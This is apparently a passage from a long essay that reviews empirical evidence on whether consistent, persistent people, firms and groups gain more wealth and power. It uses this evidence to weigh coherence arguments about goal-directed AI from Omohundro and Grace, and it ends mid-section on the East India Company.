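The average score was 0.88, so participants typically behaved as if they were wasting about 12 per cent of their money. People with high incomes scored about 0.03 higher than people with low incomes, and those under 35 scored about 0.05 higher than those over 65.

Choi and colleagues compared each household's wealth with the score of whoever managed its finances. Their main analysis covered 517 households and allowed for income, age, education, occupation and family. When the manager's score was one standard deviation higher (about 0.13 on the index), the household had about 18 per cent more wealth, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 35 per cent.

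Some other difference between people could explain the link between consistency and wealth. For example, if high scorers were richer only because they had earned more in the past, controlling for past income should shrink the link. Choi and colleagues added several such controls. The table shows the extra wealth associated with each standard deviation of consistency, calculated from their results.

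| Control added | Households | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to risk, and conscientiousness | 517 | 18% | 19% |
| Score on a three-question reasoning test | 517 | 18% | 16% |
| Household income in 2004 and 2006 | 449 | 26% | 25% |
| Expected chance of living to 80 | 414 | 16% | 16% |

None of the controls made much difference. But they did not include inheritance or parents' wealth, and three questions are a weak measure of intelligence, especially as many participants never answered them. Choi and colleagues also measured wealth and consistency at around the same time, so they can't rule out that being well off helps people choose carefully.

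Housing offers a partial explanation. Households with more consistent managers were more likely to own a home and kept a smaller share of their wealth in bank accounts. Dutch tax law strongly favoured homes bought with a mortgage, so buying one was often a good financial decision. Some of their wealth advantage may therefore come from responding sensibly to one country's tax rules.

Choi and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, but it added almost nothing to their prediction of wealth once they accounted for the ordinary consistency score. The stricter score penalises choices that are perfectly consistent but waste money, such as always putting every point in the first account, even when it is the more expensive one. The average was 0.73, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary score. They suspect that the stricter score is a noisier measure of the same ability.

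Consistency on one task also only weakly predicts consistency on another. Of the Dutch participants, 624 had taken part in an earlier experiment on risky choices, from which other researchers had estimated how often each person chose at random. The correlation between the two measures of consistency was only 0.18. Both predicted wealth, and each still had some predictive value when the two were considered together. A single score may therefore understate how much choice consistency matters.

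### Self-control from childhood to middle age

Persistence takes longer to study, because researchers have to wait to see who keeps going. *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues, 2011) followed about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers, observers and the children themselves rated the children's self-control. The ratings covered persistence at tasks, restlessness, acting before thinking and difficulty waiting for a turn.

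By the age of 32, participants who had shown less self-control as children were worse at saving, less likely to own a home and more likely to have trouble with credit. This pattern held after the researchers allowed for IQ and social class. It also held across the whole range, so even children with above-average self-control did less well than those at the top. Duke University (2011) reports in a factsheet on the findings that 96 per cent of surviving participants took part at 32. High participation matters in a study of persistence because the least persistent people might otherwise drop out.

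Some of the damage came from a few early mistakes. Children with low self-control were more likely to start smoking, become teenage parents or leave school without qualifications. These mistakes can limit a person's options for decades, even if they behave sensibly afterwards. But people who had avoided all three still did worse at 32 if they had shown little self-control as children.

*The Dunedin Multidisciplinary Health and Development Study*, the Dunedin researchers' project overview, claims that childhood self-control is more important than social class or IQ for predicting adult wealth, health and crime. Moffitt (2022) adds that the pattern looked the same among children from high-income families and among those with above-average IQ.

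In a second New Zealand study, *Childhood self-control and adult outcomes*, Fergusson, Boden and Horwood used similar ratings of self-control for 1,265 children born in Christchurch in 1977. As in Dunedin, self-control predicted most outcomes, 13 of 14 by the age of 30. After they adjusted for aggression, disobedience and other conduct problems in childhood, as well as for sex, class and IQ, only four links remained statistically significant: violent offending, dependence on welfare, getting a degree and income.

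Fergusson and colleagues conclude that other childhood differences largely explain the apparent effects of self-control. That may be too strong, because one of those differences, conduct problems, had a correlation of −0.76 with self-control. Adjusting for conduct problems therefore probably removes part of self-control's own effect. Three of the four links that remained after adjustment concern education and money, the outcomes closest to wealth. Self-control probably does help people earn more, though by less than the original findings suggest.

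Comparisons within families partly support this. Moffitt's team also studied 500 pairs of non-identical British twins. The twin with less self-control at five was more likely to be smoking, struggling at school or behaving badly at 12, even though both had the same parents and home. However, the twins were too young for the team to compare their wealth, and non-identical twins still differ genetically.

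The best evidence would come from teaching some children self-control and seeing whether they became richer adults. Researchers have tested such training, but Moffitt says in National Geographic's *Self-control in childhood predicts health and wealth in adulthood* that "the decisive answer is not in yet", and warns that many of the trials lost a lot of participants or were not properly blinded.

### Conscientiousness and grit

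In a commentary on the Dunedin findings, the psychologist Angela Duckworth (2011) describes self-control as being good at doing what we "want to want", which often differs from what we want. On this description, self-control involves internal coordination as well as persistence.

In adults, psychologists more often measure conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, careful and hard-working. Murray Barrick and Michael Mount reviewed many earlier studies in *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance* (1991) and found that, of the five broad personality traits, only conscientiousness predicted good performance in every type of job they examined, though the relationship was modest. In the Dutch study, people who were one standard deviation more conscientious had about 9 per cent more wealth, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

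Duckworth's concept of grit seems more relevant to the argument about humans. She and her colleagues defined it in 2007 as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. They measured it with a questionnaire about how hard people work despite setbacks and whether their interests stay the same from year to year.

Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms pooled the research on grit in *Much Ado About Grit* (2017). They found that people's grit scores were so close to their conscientiousness scores that grit added little to predictions of performance. Perseverance predicted performance better than keeping the same interests, which is the other half of the grit questionnaire. This is some evidence against the view that success depends on devotion to a single goal. Someone who works hard at law for five years and then equally hard at politics may do as well as someone who never changed fields.

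### Personality and rank at work

Wealth and power are different. A lawyer can earn a lot and still have little say in how her firm operates. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) studied power directly in *People with disagreeable personalities*, defining it as the capacity to influence others by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them.

Anderson and colleagues ran two studies, with 457 and 214 participants, of people who had filled in personality questionnaires as students at American universities. About 14 years later, the researchers asked them about their power, their rank and how much control they had over subordinates. Having power at work could not have influenced the questionnaire answers, because participants gave them before starting their careers.

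Outgoing, energetic students had more power later. A student one standard deviation above average in extraversion ended up, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in power, ahead of roughly 60 per cent of the others. Selfish and combative students ended up with neither more nor less power than others. Intimidating people helped them, but being less generous lost them support. In someone who wanted power, these habits would be poorly coordinated, because one cancelled out the benefit of the other.

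Among the 317 participants whose grades were available to Anderson and colleagues, those with better grades did not go on to have more power. The study was not designed to measure coherence, but this result comes closest, because good grades usually take years of steady work. It is weak evidence against the idea that persistence helps people gain power, since everyone in the study had already got into university and most of the least persistent people probably had not.

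People in organisations with a combative culture had less power. This difference was nearly as large as the one for extraversion in the first study and somewhat larger in the second. Older participants and men had more power in the first study, but not clearly in the second. Only about a third of the people invited to the first study replied, although their personalities were similar to those of people who didn't.

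Politics may work differently. Medical Xpress (2020) quotes Anderson as saying the findings do not directly address electoral politics, though he expects alliances to matter there too. If he is right, a politician's power depends heavily on other people's continued support, which her consistency can influence but not guarantee.

### Does power make people more consistent?

Power may also make people more consistent. In experiments described in *Power and Goal Pursuit* (2007), the psychologist Ana Guinote made some people feel powerful and others powerless. Those who felt powerful decided more quickly what to do, started sooner and persisted longer when a task was difficult. In *The Power to Be Me* (2011), Michael Kraus, Serena Chen and Dacher Keltner reported that people with more power described themselves more consistently across situations.

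Brief laboratory experiments on power deserve some caution. In the best-known case, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported in 2010 that holding an expansive posture for a few minutes changed people's hormone levels and made them more willing to take risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much larger group in 2015, participants said they felt more powerful, but their hormone levels and risk-taking did not change. This doesn't refute Guinote, who used other methods, but feeling powerful for a few minutes may have little to do with holding power for years. The result from Kraus and colleagues has a further weakness, since people can describe themselves consistently and behave quite differently from one setting to the next.

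Real power could still make people more persistent simply by giving them staff. A government minister's staff keep her diary, turn away visitors and chase unfinished work, so she may finish more of what she starts after taking office even if her character hasn't changed. Anyone who compares ministers with ordinary citizens could then conclude that persistence helped the ministers gain power, even if it came from having power.

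### Consistency against birth, position and luck

Even if all of these links are causal, they explain little of the difference between people. In the Dutch comparison, income, age, education, occupation, family and choice consistency together account for about 18 per cent of the variation in wealth (on a logarithmic scale). Choice consistency alone accounts for only about 1 per cent, judging from its reported margin of error. Someone who went from an average consistency score to a perfect one could expect about 17 per cent more wealth, whereas a household at the 75th percentile of wealth had about 22 times as much as one at the 25th.

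The unexplained 82 per cent includes inheritance, luck, and mistakes in what people reported, and the study can't separate them. But having richer parents could plausibly matter more than consistency. A couple whose parents gave them €50,000 towards a house would receive more than half the median household's total wealth of €93,000.

Position can matter even more for power. Henry VI became king of England before his first birthday, when he was too young to pursue any goal for more than a few minutes. He held the office without its power, since other people ruled in his name until he grew up, but nobody more persistent could have competed for the office.

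Small advantages can still add up over a lifetime. If consistent choices made a family's savings grow by an extra half a per cent each year, the family would have 19 per cent more after 35 years, which is about the size of the Dutch association.

### What a wider range of coherence might do

Comparisons between people can't show what would happen to an agent far more or far less coherent than any of them. Airlines reject applicants with very poor eyesight, so eyesight may not predict much about which of their pilots fly best, even though a blind pilot could not land a plane. Similarly, almost everyone in these studies could hold a conversation, follow instructions and turn up when expected. An AI system that forgot its task every few minutes would be outside the range the studies cover, and persistence could matter far more for it than for the people studied.

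The studies may also understate the effect because their measurements are noisy. Twenty-five choices give only a rough idea of how consistent someone is. But if half of the variation in the Dutch scores were noise, correcting for it would raise the share of the variation in wealth that consistency explains from about 1 per cent to only about 2 per cent.

Institutions also protect people from their own inconsistency. Nearly everyone in the Netherlands has a public pension, and most workers also have one through their employer. Choi and colleagues left pensions out of their measure of wealth, but people who know they will get a pension have less need to be careful with other savings. Without such pensions, inconsistent people might fall much further behind consistent people.

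On the other hand, the comparisons may overstate the effect of coherence by itself. Employers promote reliable people partly because they trust them, and banks lend to them for the same reason. An equally persistent agent that nobody trusted would miss out on those rewards. Rank is also relative. A manager who becomes more persistent may overtake her colleagues, but if all of them did, the company would still have only one chief executive.

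## Does competition punish inconsistency?

Consistency seems to bring individuals only a modest advantage, but competition could still reduce inconsistency. People who keep losing money through inconsistent choices might learn to avoid them, and firms that keep losing money this way might close, leaving more consistent firms behind. Omohundro relied on a similar idea when he predicted that machines would repair their circular preferences so that other agents could not exploit them.

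### Losing money in circles

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a story set in 1955, in which a dean offers a new professor three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year. Suppose B offers a lower rank at $5,500, and C an even lower rank at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because one step in rank matters more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up.

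She starts with A. The dean offers to swap it for C for a $25 fee, and she agrees. She then pays $25 to swap C for B, and another $25 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $75 less, and the dean can begin again. After ten rounds she has lost $750, although she wanted every trade.

This works only if the dean knows what she prefers and she considers each offer by itself. If she remembers the last round, or sees the next one coming, she can refuse. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps that work even on people who plan ahead, but she can avoid those by staying away from the dean, without giving up her circular preferences.

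### How much could a trader take from real shoppers?

Inconsistent shopping can also cost money. The shopper who contradicted herself over tea and rice bought the basket (2,4) at prices (1,2) on Monday, and (4,2) at prices (2,1) on Tuesday. She spent 10 each day. A trader could buy Tuesday's basket on Monday, when it costs 8, and sell it to her on Tuesday for 10. He could buy Monday's basket on Tuesday, also for 8, and sell it to her for 10 when Monday's prices return. Call the baskets x and x′, and the prices she paid for them p and p′, and let p·x be the cost of basket x at prices p. The trader's profit is

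p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x) = (10 − 8) + (10 − 8) = 4

He makes 4 of the 20 she spends, or 20 per cent. She pays him no more than the shop would charge, so she may never notice a loss. But she could have had the same food for 16 by buying each basket on the other day.

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) uses this percentage to measure how inconsistent people are. It also detects the conflict that the efficiency index missed, in which the shopper bought (4,3) on Tuesday. In that case, a trader could have made 3 out of the 21 she spent, or 14 per cent.

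They applied the measure to two years of supermarket records from 494 households in an American city, covering foods such as cereal, coffee and eggs. About 80 per cent of the households (396) contradicted themselves at least once. The typical contradiction was small, worth about 6 per cent of food spending, or about $12.80 for a household spending the average of $213 a month. Only a handful of households had typical losses above 10 per cent.

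Some of these contradictions may not be real. The records listed shelf prices, but customers with coupons paid less. Echenique and colleagues could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained all the contradictions. However, their test tends to miss real inconsistency, so this result is weak evidence that the households were consistent.

They also simulated households that divided their budgets at random. Only three or four in 494 contradicted themselves, far fewer than among the real households. The economist Gary Becker explained in 1962 why random shoppers can look sensible. When something gets more expensive, the same money buys less of it, so even people who aren't thinking about prices tend to buy less. A household can therefore be safe from this kind of trader without making good decisions.

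No such trader was at work in the supermarkets. A trader would have to know each household's habits, store the groceries and deliver them, in return for perhaps $13 a month.

### Do losses teach people to be consistent?

Preference reversals are easier to exploit. Suppose a woman would buy or sell a long shot for $5 and a safer bet for $4, but chooses the safer bet when offered either one. A trader sells her the long shot for $5, lets her swap it for the safer bet, and buys that back for $4. She ends up with no bet and $1 less.

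Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people through trades like these. Anyone whose prices conflicted with their choices had to make the full cycle of trades and lost money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, recount that people quickly learned to give answers nobody could exploit and applied the lesson to new pairs of bets. In later experiments by Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren, hearing about hypothetical money pumps had a similar effect, even though nobody lost anything.

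So people can learn consistency from being exploited, at least when they lose money within minutes and can see why. Loomes and colleagues doubt that this happens much elsewhere. They point out that people rarely meet an obvious money pump outside a confidence trick and probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring strangers who come to the door with offers. Such a rule can protect people even if their preferences remain inconsistent.

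An ordinary market punishes fewer mistakes. Suppose a bet is worth £4 to a man, but he bids £5 for it at an auction where every successful bidder pays the same price. If the price is £3, he gets a bargain. If it is £6, he buys nothing. He loses money only if the price falls between £4 and £5, so he could overbid for years without noticing.

To find out what people learn in such a market, Loomes and colleagues had 175 students trade two bets in small groups. The safer bet gave an 81 per cent chance of £4, and the long shot gave a 19 per cent chance of £18. The students bought and sold each bet in auctions that ran for six rounds, with nobody there to exploit them. At the end, they chose the bet they preferred. The table shows how many students made a choice that conflicted with their prices.

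| Type of auction | Round | Chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling | 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying | 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying | 6 | 41 | 12 |

Six rounds of trading barely changed the total number of reversals. Cox and Grether had earlier found that reversals became less common in a repeated auction, but the prices set by the students in their experiment drifted towards the prices they had just seen, so some of the apparent improvement may have been imitation.

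Trading did reduce a different inconsistency, which economists call the endowment effect. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. This gap narrowed over the six rounds, and among the traders whose bids set the market price, it became too small to distinguish from zero.

List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, found the same in real markets, including one for sports cards and memorabilia. He gave people one of two items at random and offered to swap it for the other. If the item they received made no difference, about half should have swapped. Ordinary visitors swapped much less often, while experienced dealers came close to half. List's tests suggested that experience itself mattered, not just the kind of people who become dealers. In a second paper with the same main title, List (2011) gave some people trading experience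 as part of the experiment and again found that experience alone could remove the effect. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, report considerable evidence that markets make people more rational in general.

But experience doesn't remove every inconsistency. Loomes and colleagues cite another of List's studies, in which professional card dealers sometimes valued a set of cards more highly than the same set with extra cards added. Dealers trade cards all day, so they have constant practice at giving them up, but they may have much less practice at valuing unusual bundles. People in markets seem to learn to avoid the particular mistakes that often and visibly lose them money.

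### Firms that profit from inconsistent customers

A business that makes money from its customers' inconsistency has a reason to preserve it. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them more than $17. With a ten-visit pass, each visit would have cost $10. Over their whole membership, they lost an average of about $600 by not using the passes.

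Most likely, people expected to go more often than they did. Those who eventually cancelled had typically kept paying for more than two full months after their last visit. They failed to persist and misjudged how persistent they would be. The loss is much larger than anything a trader could have taken from the supermarket shoppers, but people pay it in monthly instalments and no one points it out.

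Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (2006) explain in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* why a rival might not win these customers by telling them the truth. Suppose a hotel room costs 100 to provide, and half the guests spend 20 on the minibar despite planning not to. If the minibar charge is pure profit, competition will push the price of a room down to 90. Careless guests then pay 110 in total and careful guests pay 90. Another hotel could charge 100, remove the minibar and warn everyone about minibar charges. But a guest who takes the warning seriously can go to the first hotel, leave the minibar shut and pay 90, so the honest hotel gains no customers from the warning it paid for.

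Competition does limit how much firms can take overall. If several deans offered the professor the same contracts, each could attract her by charging less for a change, until the fee covered only the paperwork. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general result of this kind. In a competitive economy, people with inconsistent preferences over time and wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour still don't make a series of trades that simply leaves them with less, although a monopolist could exploit the same people.

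Real trades have costs, which weakens the protection. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that when trading is costly, people may make a series of trades that loses them money, but plausibly only if they are wrong about how they will behave later. The gym members made this mistake. A person can also make choices she will regret without anyone exploiting her. If she spends her savings on holidays at a fair price, she will still be short of money when she retires.

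The protection counts against the idea that competition makes people coherent. When the fee for changing contracts falls to almost nothing, the professor can keep switching in circles and lose almost no money, so she is safer but has less reason to become consistent.

### Selection without learning

Competition could make firms more consistent even if nobody learned anything. The economist Armen Alchian made this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving. They would have got through by luck, though they might look far-sighted. If the petrol stations moved to another road, different travellers would get through.

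In the same way, firms that happen to behave profitably stay open, whatever their reasons, and the others run out of money. A shop that keeps to one pricing policy because its owner is too lazy to change it may outlast a rival whose policy changes with every new manager. An economist who looked only at the surviving shops could describe them as if their owners had planned their success.

Competition punishes inconsistency only under certain conditions. Firms have to differ, and each has to keep its habits long enough for its current profits to help predict its later behaviour. Those habits must affect profits enough for the effect to be distinguishable from luck. Conditions mustn't change so fast that a profitable habit becomes unprofitable within a year. And firms that lose money have to shrink or close, which may not happen if they have a monopoly, a government subsidy or a rich owner.

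Selection can also be slow. Suppose that consistent firms start with 10 per cent of a market and grow by 5 per cent a year, while inconsistent firms grow by 3 per cent. The consistent firms would have about 22 per cent of the market after 50 years, 43 per cent after 100 and 84 per cent after 200. Few markets stay the same for that long. If inconsistency instead made firms shrink by 20 per cent a year, consistent firms would have more than half the market within a decade. Competition should therefore remove inconsistency much faster when it does firms serious harm than when it only slows their growth slightly.

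In Alchian's account, surviving firms also only have to make a profit and do better than their actual competitors, not be the best firms possible. If every shop in town is badly run, one that is run slightly better than the rest will do well.

Selection also does not favour consistency as such. Someone with perfectly consistent preferences who kept buying lottery tickets would be among the first to go bankrupt. Some mistakes may even help. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, Bradford De Long and colleagues (1991) modelled investors whose mistaken beliefs lead them to take bigger risks than they realise. Because risky investments pay more on average, these investors can end up with much of the wealth.

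Individuals face much weaker selection against inconsistency than firms do. A firm that loses 6 per cent of its revenue to inconsistent decisions may close, but a household that wastes 6 per cent of its food budget can keep buying food. This may be one reason inconsistency is still so common among consumers.

### Is there a general push towards coherence?

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that incoherent agents of any kind face some pressure to become more coherent. The pressure can come from the agent itself, if it notices its own waste and reforms, from its makers, from a process that selects for success, or from competition with more coherent agents.

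She was replying to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature twitching on the ground, for example, might want to make exactly those twitches. If so, the demand for coherence rules out no behaviour and cannot show that an AI system will pursue goals dangerously.

Grace answers that coherence depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on what it does. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is arguing over whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car is more likely to drive off later, once the couple settles the argument.

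She also imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts $1 off in exchange for the user going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the $5 one. The program might have wanted exactly these deals. But if it wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

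Grace expects such changes to make agents more effective as well as more consistent. An agent that sometimes pushes for a result and sometimes against it wastes effort, like a company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different plans. She guesses that an agent will usually become a less wasteful version of what it was, and will rarely end up wanting something bizarre like the twitches. For example, an agent that valued a red ball at anything from 10 to 15 blue ones will probably settle on about 12. She says this is a guess about most agents, not a proof.

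AI systems may face stronger pressure to be consistent than people do, because a developer can test a system thousands of times and retrain it, while a person has to find and fix her own contradictions. Grace points out that this pressure applies even to a system with no internal conflict. If a man refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and his AI assistant buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays, the man has a reason to correct it.

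But customers may not want assistants that come close to maximising anything. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. If maximisers tend to cause damage when given a slightly wrong goal, buyers have a reason to avoid them. Competition might then favour systems that behave consistently across situations and persist with a given task, without pushing them towards a single ranking of everything.

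The strength of the pressure also matters. Grace notes that it must be finite, so evidence is needed to tell how fast it would change a given system. In people it has been weak. They still make the choices that Allais described, and Grace writes that hundreds of thousands of years have not "whipped" them "into coherence". People may also have faced pressure towards inconsistency, if hypocrisy helps social animals get along. Grace adds that machines might change much faster, since computers have already done things that took biological and cultural evolution a very long time.

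Her agent with circular preferences over fruit shows how little a repair can achieve. Suppose the agent pays $1 for any swap it prefers and makes equal swaps for free. It starts with a banana, pays for an apple, then a pear, then an orange, and swaps the orange for a banana, which it values equally. It has lost $3. If it then decides to value oranges and pears equally, the swap from pear to orange becomes free, but it still loses $2 per cycle on the apple and the pear.

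Grace calls the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones, although on these assumptions the agent loses a third less money. The agent could break the circle by deciding that it prefers apples to pears, but comparing oranges with pears doesn't show it that this is the preference to change.

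## Are firms and states more coherent than their members?

Competition can put a firm out of business if it keeps making inconsistent decisions, so firms have more reason than households to avoid them. But unlike a person deciding alone, a firm has to form its views from those of many people, which can produce contradictions that none of them holds.

### A court that contradicts itself

Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if he had a valid contract and his conduct was of a kind that would break it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses a case like this, taken from legal scholars, with the following votes.

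| | Valid contract? | Conduct that would break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict one another, even though each judge's answers are consistent. If each judge independently had an equal chance of holding any of the four possible combinations of views on the first two questions, this would happen in about 9 per cent of cases.

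The court could vote only on the first two questions and deduce the third. The builder would then lose, although two of the three judges think he should win. Keeping a group consistent can even mean overruling every member. In another of List and Pettit's examples, workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Suppose there are three workers and each doubts a different condition. All three would oppose the sacrifice, but each condition would pass by two votes to one, so voting on the conditions would commit them to the sacrifice anyway.

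List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. They consider any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its denial. A rule for turning the members' judgements into the group's might reasonably meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgements, provided that each member's own judgements are rational.
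- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which judgements.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on each claim depends only on what members think of that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No rule that meets all three can guarantee rational judgements for the group. "Rational" here means that the group accepts either a claim or its denial, but not both, for every claim on the list, and accepts any listed claim that follows from others it has accepted.

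To prove the result for three judges, let P be the claim that the contract was valid and Q the claim that the conduct would break it, so the builder is liable if "P and Q" is true. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the denial of "P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so the court must treat these three claims alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must accept "P and Q" because it rejected the denial. But "P and Q" implies P, which the court also rejected.

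A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up. Voting on premises gives up systematicity, and members may not agree on which claims are the premises. Putting one person in charge gives up anonymity. List and Pettit think company directors implicitly have this role, although shareholders can revolt. A group can also require large majorities. With three questions, requiring more than two thirds of the votes for every decision prevents contradictions. But three judges would then have to be unanimous, and this court would decide nothing.

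The problem disappears if members can be placed on a single scale so that the supporters of each claim are all at one end. Majority voting in an odd-numbered group then produces the same judgements as the middle member's, so the group is consistent if that member is. A shared outlook can therefore make a group more consistent without special rules.

Contradictions can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority votes against those cuts, the party's commitments are inconsistent unless it is willing to borrow. To keep them consistent, the party may have to overrule what most members want in September.

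An organisation that does this is a group agent, meaning that it forms judgements and pursues goals that nobody could infer by examining those of its members one by one. Someone who asked each worker about the pay sacrifice would wrongly predict that the company would reject it.

### What holds an organisation together

Most organisations decide some questions without a vote. A charter records what a railway company is for, which makes it harder for a new director to turn it into a bank. A hierarchy gives someone the authority to settle a dispute between two departments. Budgets make departments compete for the same money before anyone spends it, and accounts can reveal that one branch is selling off equipment that another is buying. Organisations can also replace staff who lose interest. A language school can hire another teacher, whereas a man who loses interest in learning Spanish stops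 going to lessons.

These arrangements don't remove the conflicts inside an organisation. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described firms as coalitions of people who want different things. Sales staff want full warehouses to deliver quickly, while the finance department wants to avoid paying for unsold stock. Cyert and March argued that firms often deal with such goals one at a time instead of ranking them. After complaints about late deliveries, a firm might build up its stock. Six months later, it might run the stock down to cut costs, until the complaints return. The firm has then reversed its earlier choice without learning anything new, which is a failure of choice consistency. Spare money and staff, which Cyert and March call slack, help firms survive this.

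Governments have similar problems. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison argued that people misunderstand the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 if they treat each government as one rational person. The Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but the crews who built the launch sites used their usual layout and no camouflage, so American analysts could recognise the sites in aerial photographs. Allison attributed this to different organisations doing the shipping and the building, each by its own routine. On the American side, the CIA and the Air Force spent days arguing over which should fly the plane that would take the photographs.

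People can blame almost any blunder on routine afterwards, and some Soviet officers had apparently reported that palm trees would hide the missiles in Cuba. Even so, two imperfectly coordinated governments brought the world close to nuclear war.

### Groups and individuals in the laboratory

Experimenters typically compare groups with individuals by giving the same task to people working alone and to small groups that have to agree on one answer. Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed this research in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* and concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts.

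In one common game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to half the average of the others' numbers wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so 25 is a good choice. But if they all work that out and pick 25, 12 or 13 is better, and the same reasoning eventually leads to zero. Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) reports that groups choose lower numbers than individuals, which suggests that they reason further ahead.

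Groups also do better on a puzzle about a woman called Linda, who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Participants say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In early research, 85 per cent of people chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Pairs and groups of three make this mistake less often than individuals.

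Some of that improvement may not require any special group ability. If 15 per cent of people see the answer and can always convince the others, a group of three will be wrong only when all three members miss it, about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals*, find that groups do particularly well when members can recognise the right answer once someone says it. Boards and cabinets face few questions whose answers are that easy to recognise.

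The results for choice consistency are weaker. Charness and Sutter, in *Suggested further reading*, list two studies that looked for violations of expected utility theory, the standard theory of consistent choice under risk, and found no systematic difference between groups and individuals. In another experiment, groups made fewer errors in risky choices, and larger groups made fewer still. But groups were less consistent than individuals when Slaughter, Bagger and Li asked people to choose between imaginary job candidates. Adding a clearly inferior third candidate should not affect a stable ranking of the first two, but it changed the preferences of groups more than those of individuals.

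Groups can also persist too long. Kugler and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had already put a lot of money into a failing project, and spending more would probably make things worse. Groups chose to continue more often than individuals did.

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases that can make leaders more warlike in foreign policy, such as taking bigger risks to avoid a loss. Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did, whether or not the group had a leader.

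Many of the other experiments measure how selfish groups are. In the trust game, one player can pass money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player passes $10 and gets half the tripled sum back, each ends up with $15. Groups tend to pass less and return less, although studies disagree about which difference is reliable. Groups are also more likely than individuals to exploit the other side in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other but both lose if both do it. Kugler and colleagues report several explanations, including that group members encourage one another's greed and expect the worst of other groups. Such a group follows its own financial interest more closely but isn't necessarily more consistent, since a generous person can also have a stable ranking of outcomes.

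These experiments are better evidence about discussion than about organisation. The groups usually consist of strangers who meet for an hour, with no charter, accounts or boss. Their members also share the same payoff and talk before deciding, which removes much of the conflict found in a real firm. *Effort and Performance* reports that group members who shared the outcome but couldn't communicate put in much less effort. Groups that could talk did as well as their best member would have done alone.

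### A company whose staff traded for themselves

The English East India Company is a better test of organisation, and its opponents, unlike the moa, could fight back. In 1600 Elizabeth I gave a group of merchants the sole English right to trade with lands east of the Cape of Good Hope. About 200 investors paid £68,373 for the first voyage. By the early 19th century, the Company ruled much of India.

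The company did this with little control over its staff. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) reports that the company's ships and trading posts in Asia were often six to eight months from London, so years could pass before the directors punished anyone. The directors also relied on employees for news of Asian markets and couldn't easily tell bad luck from dishonesty. They tried making sailors swear oaths and promise large sums as security. Edward Barlow, a first mate who later became a captain and traded for himself, described this in 1682 and left it to people's consciences to judge how well they had kept the oath.

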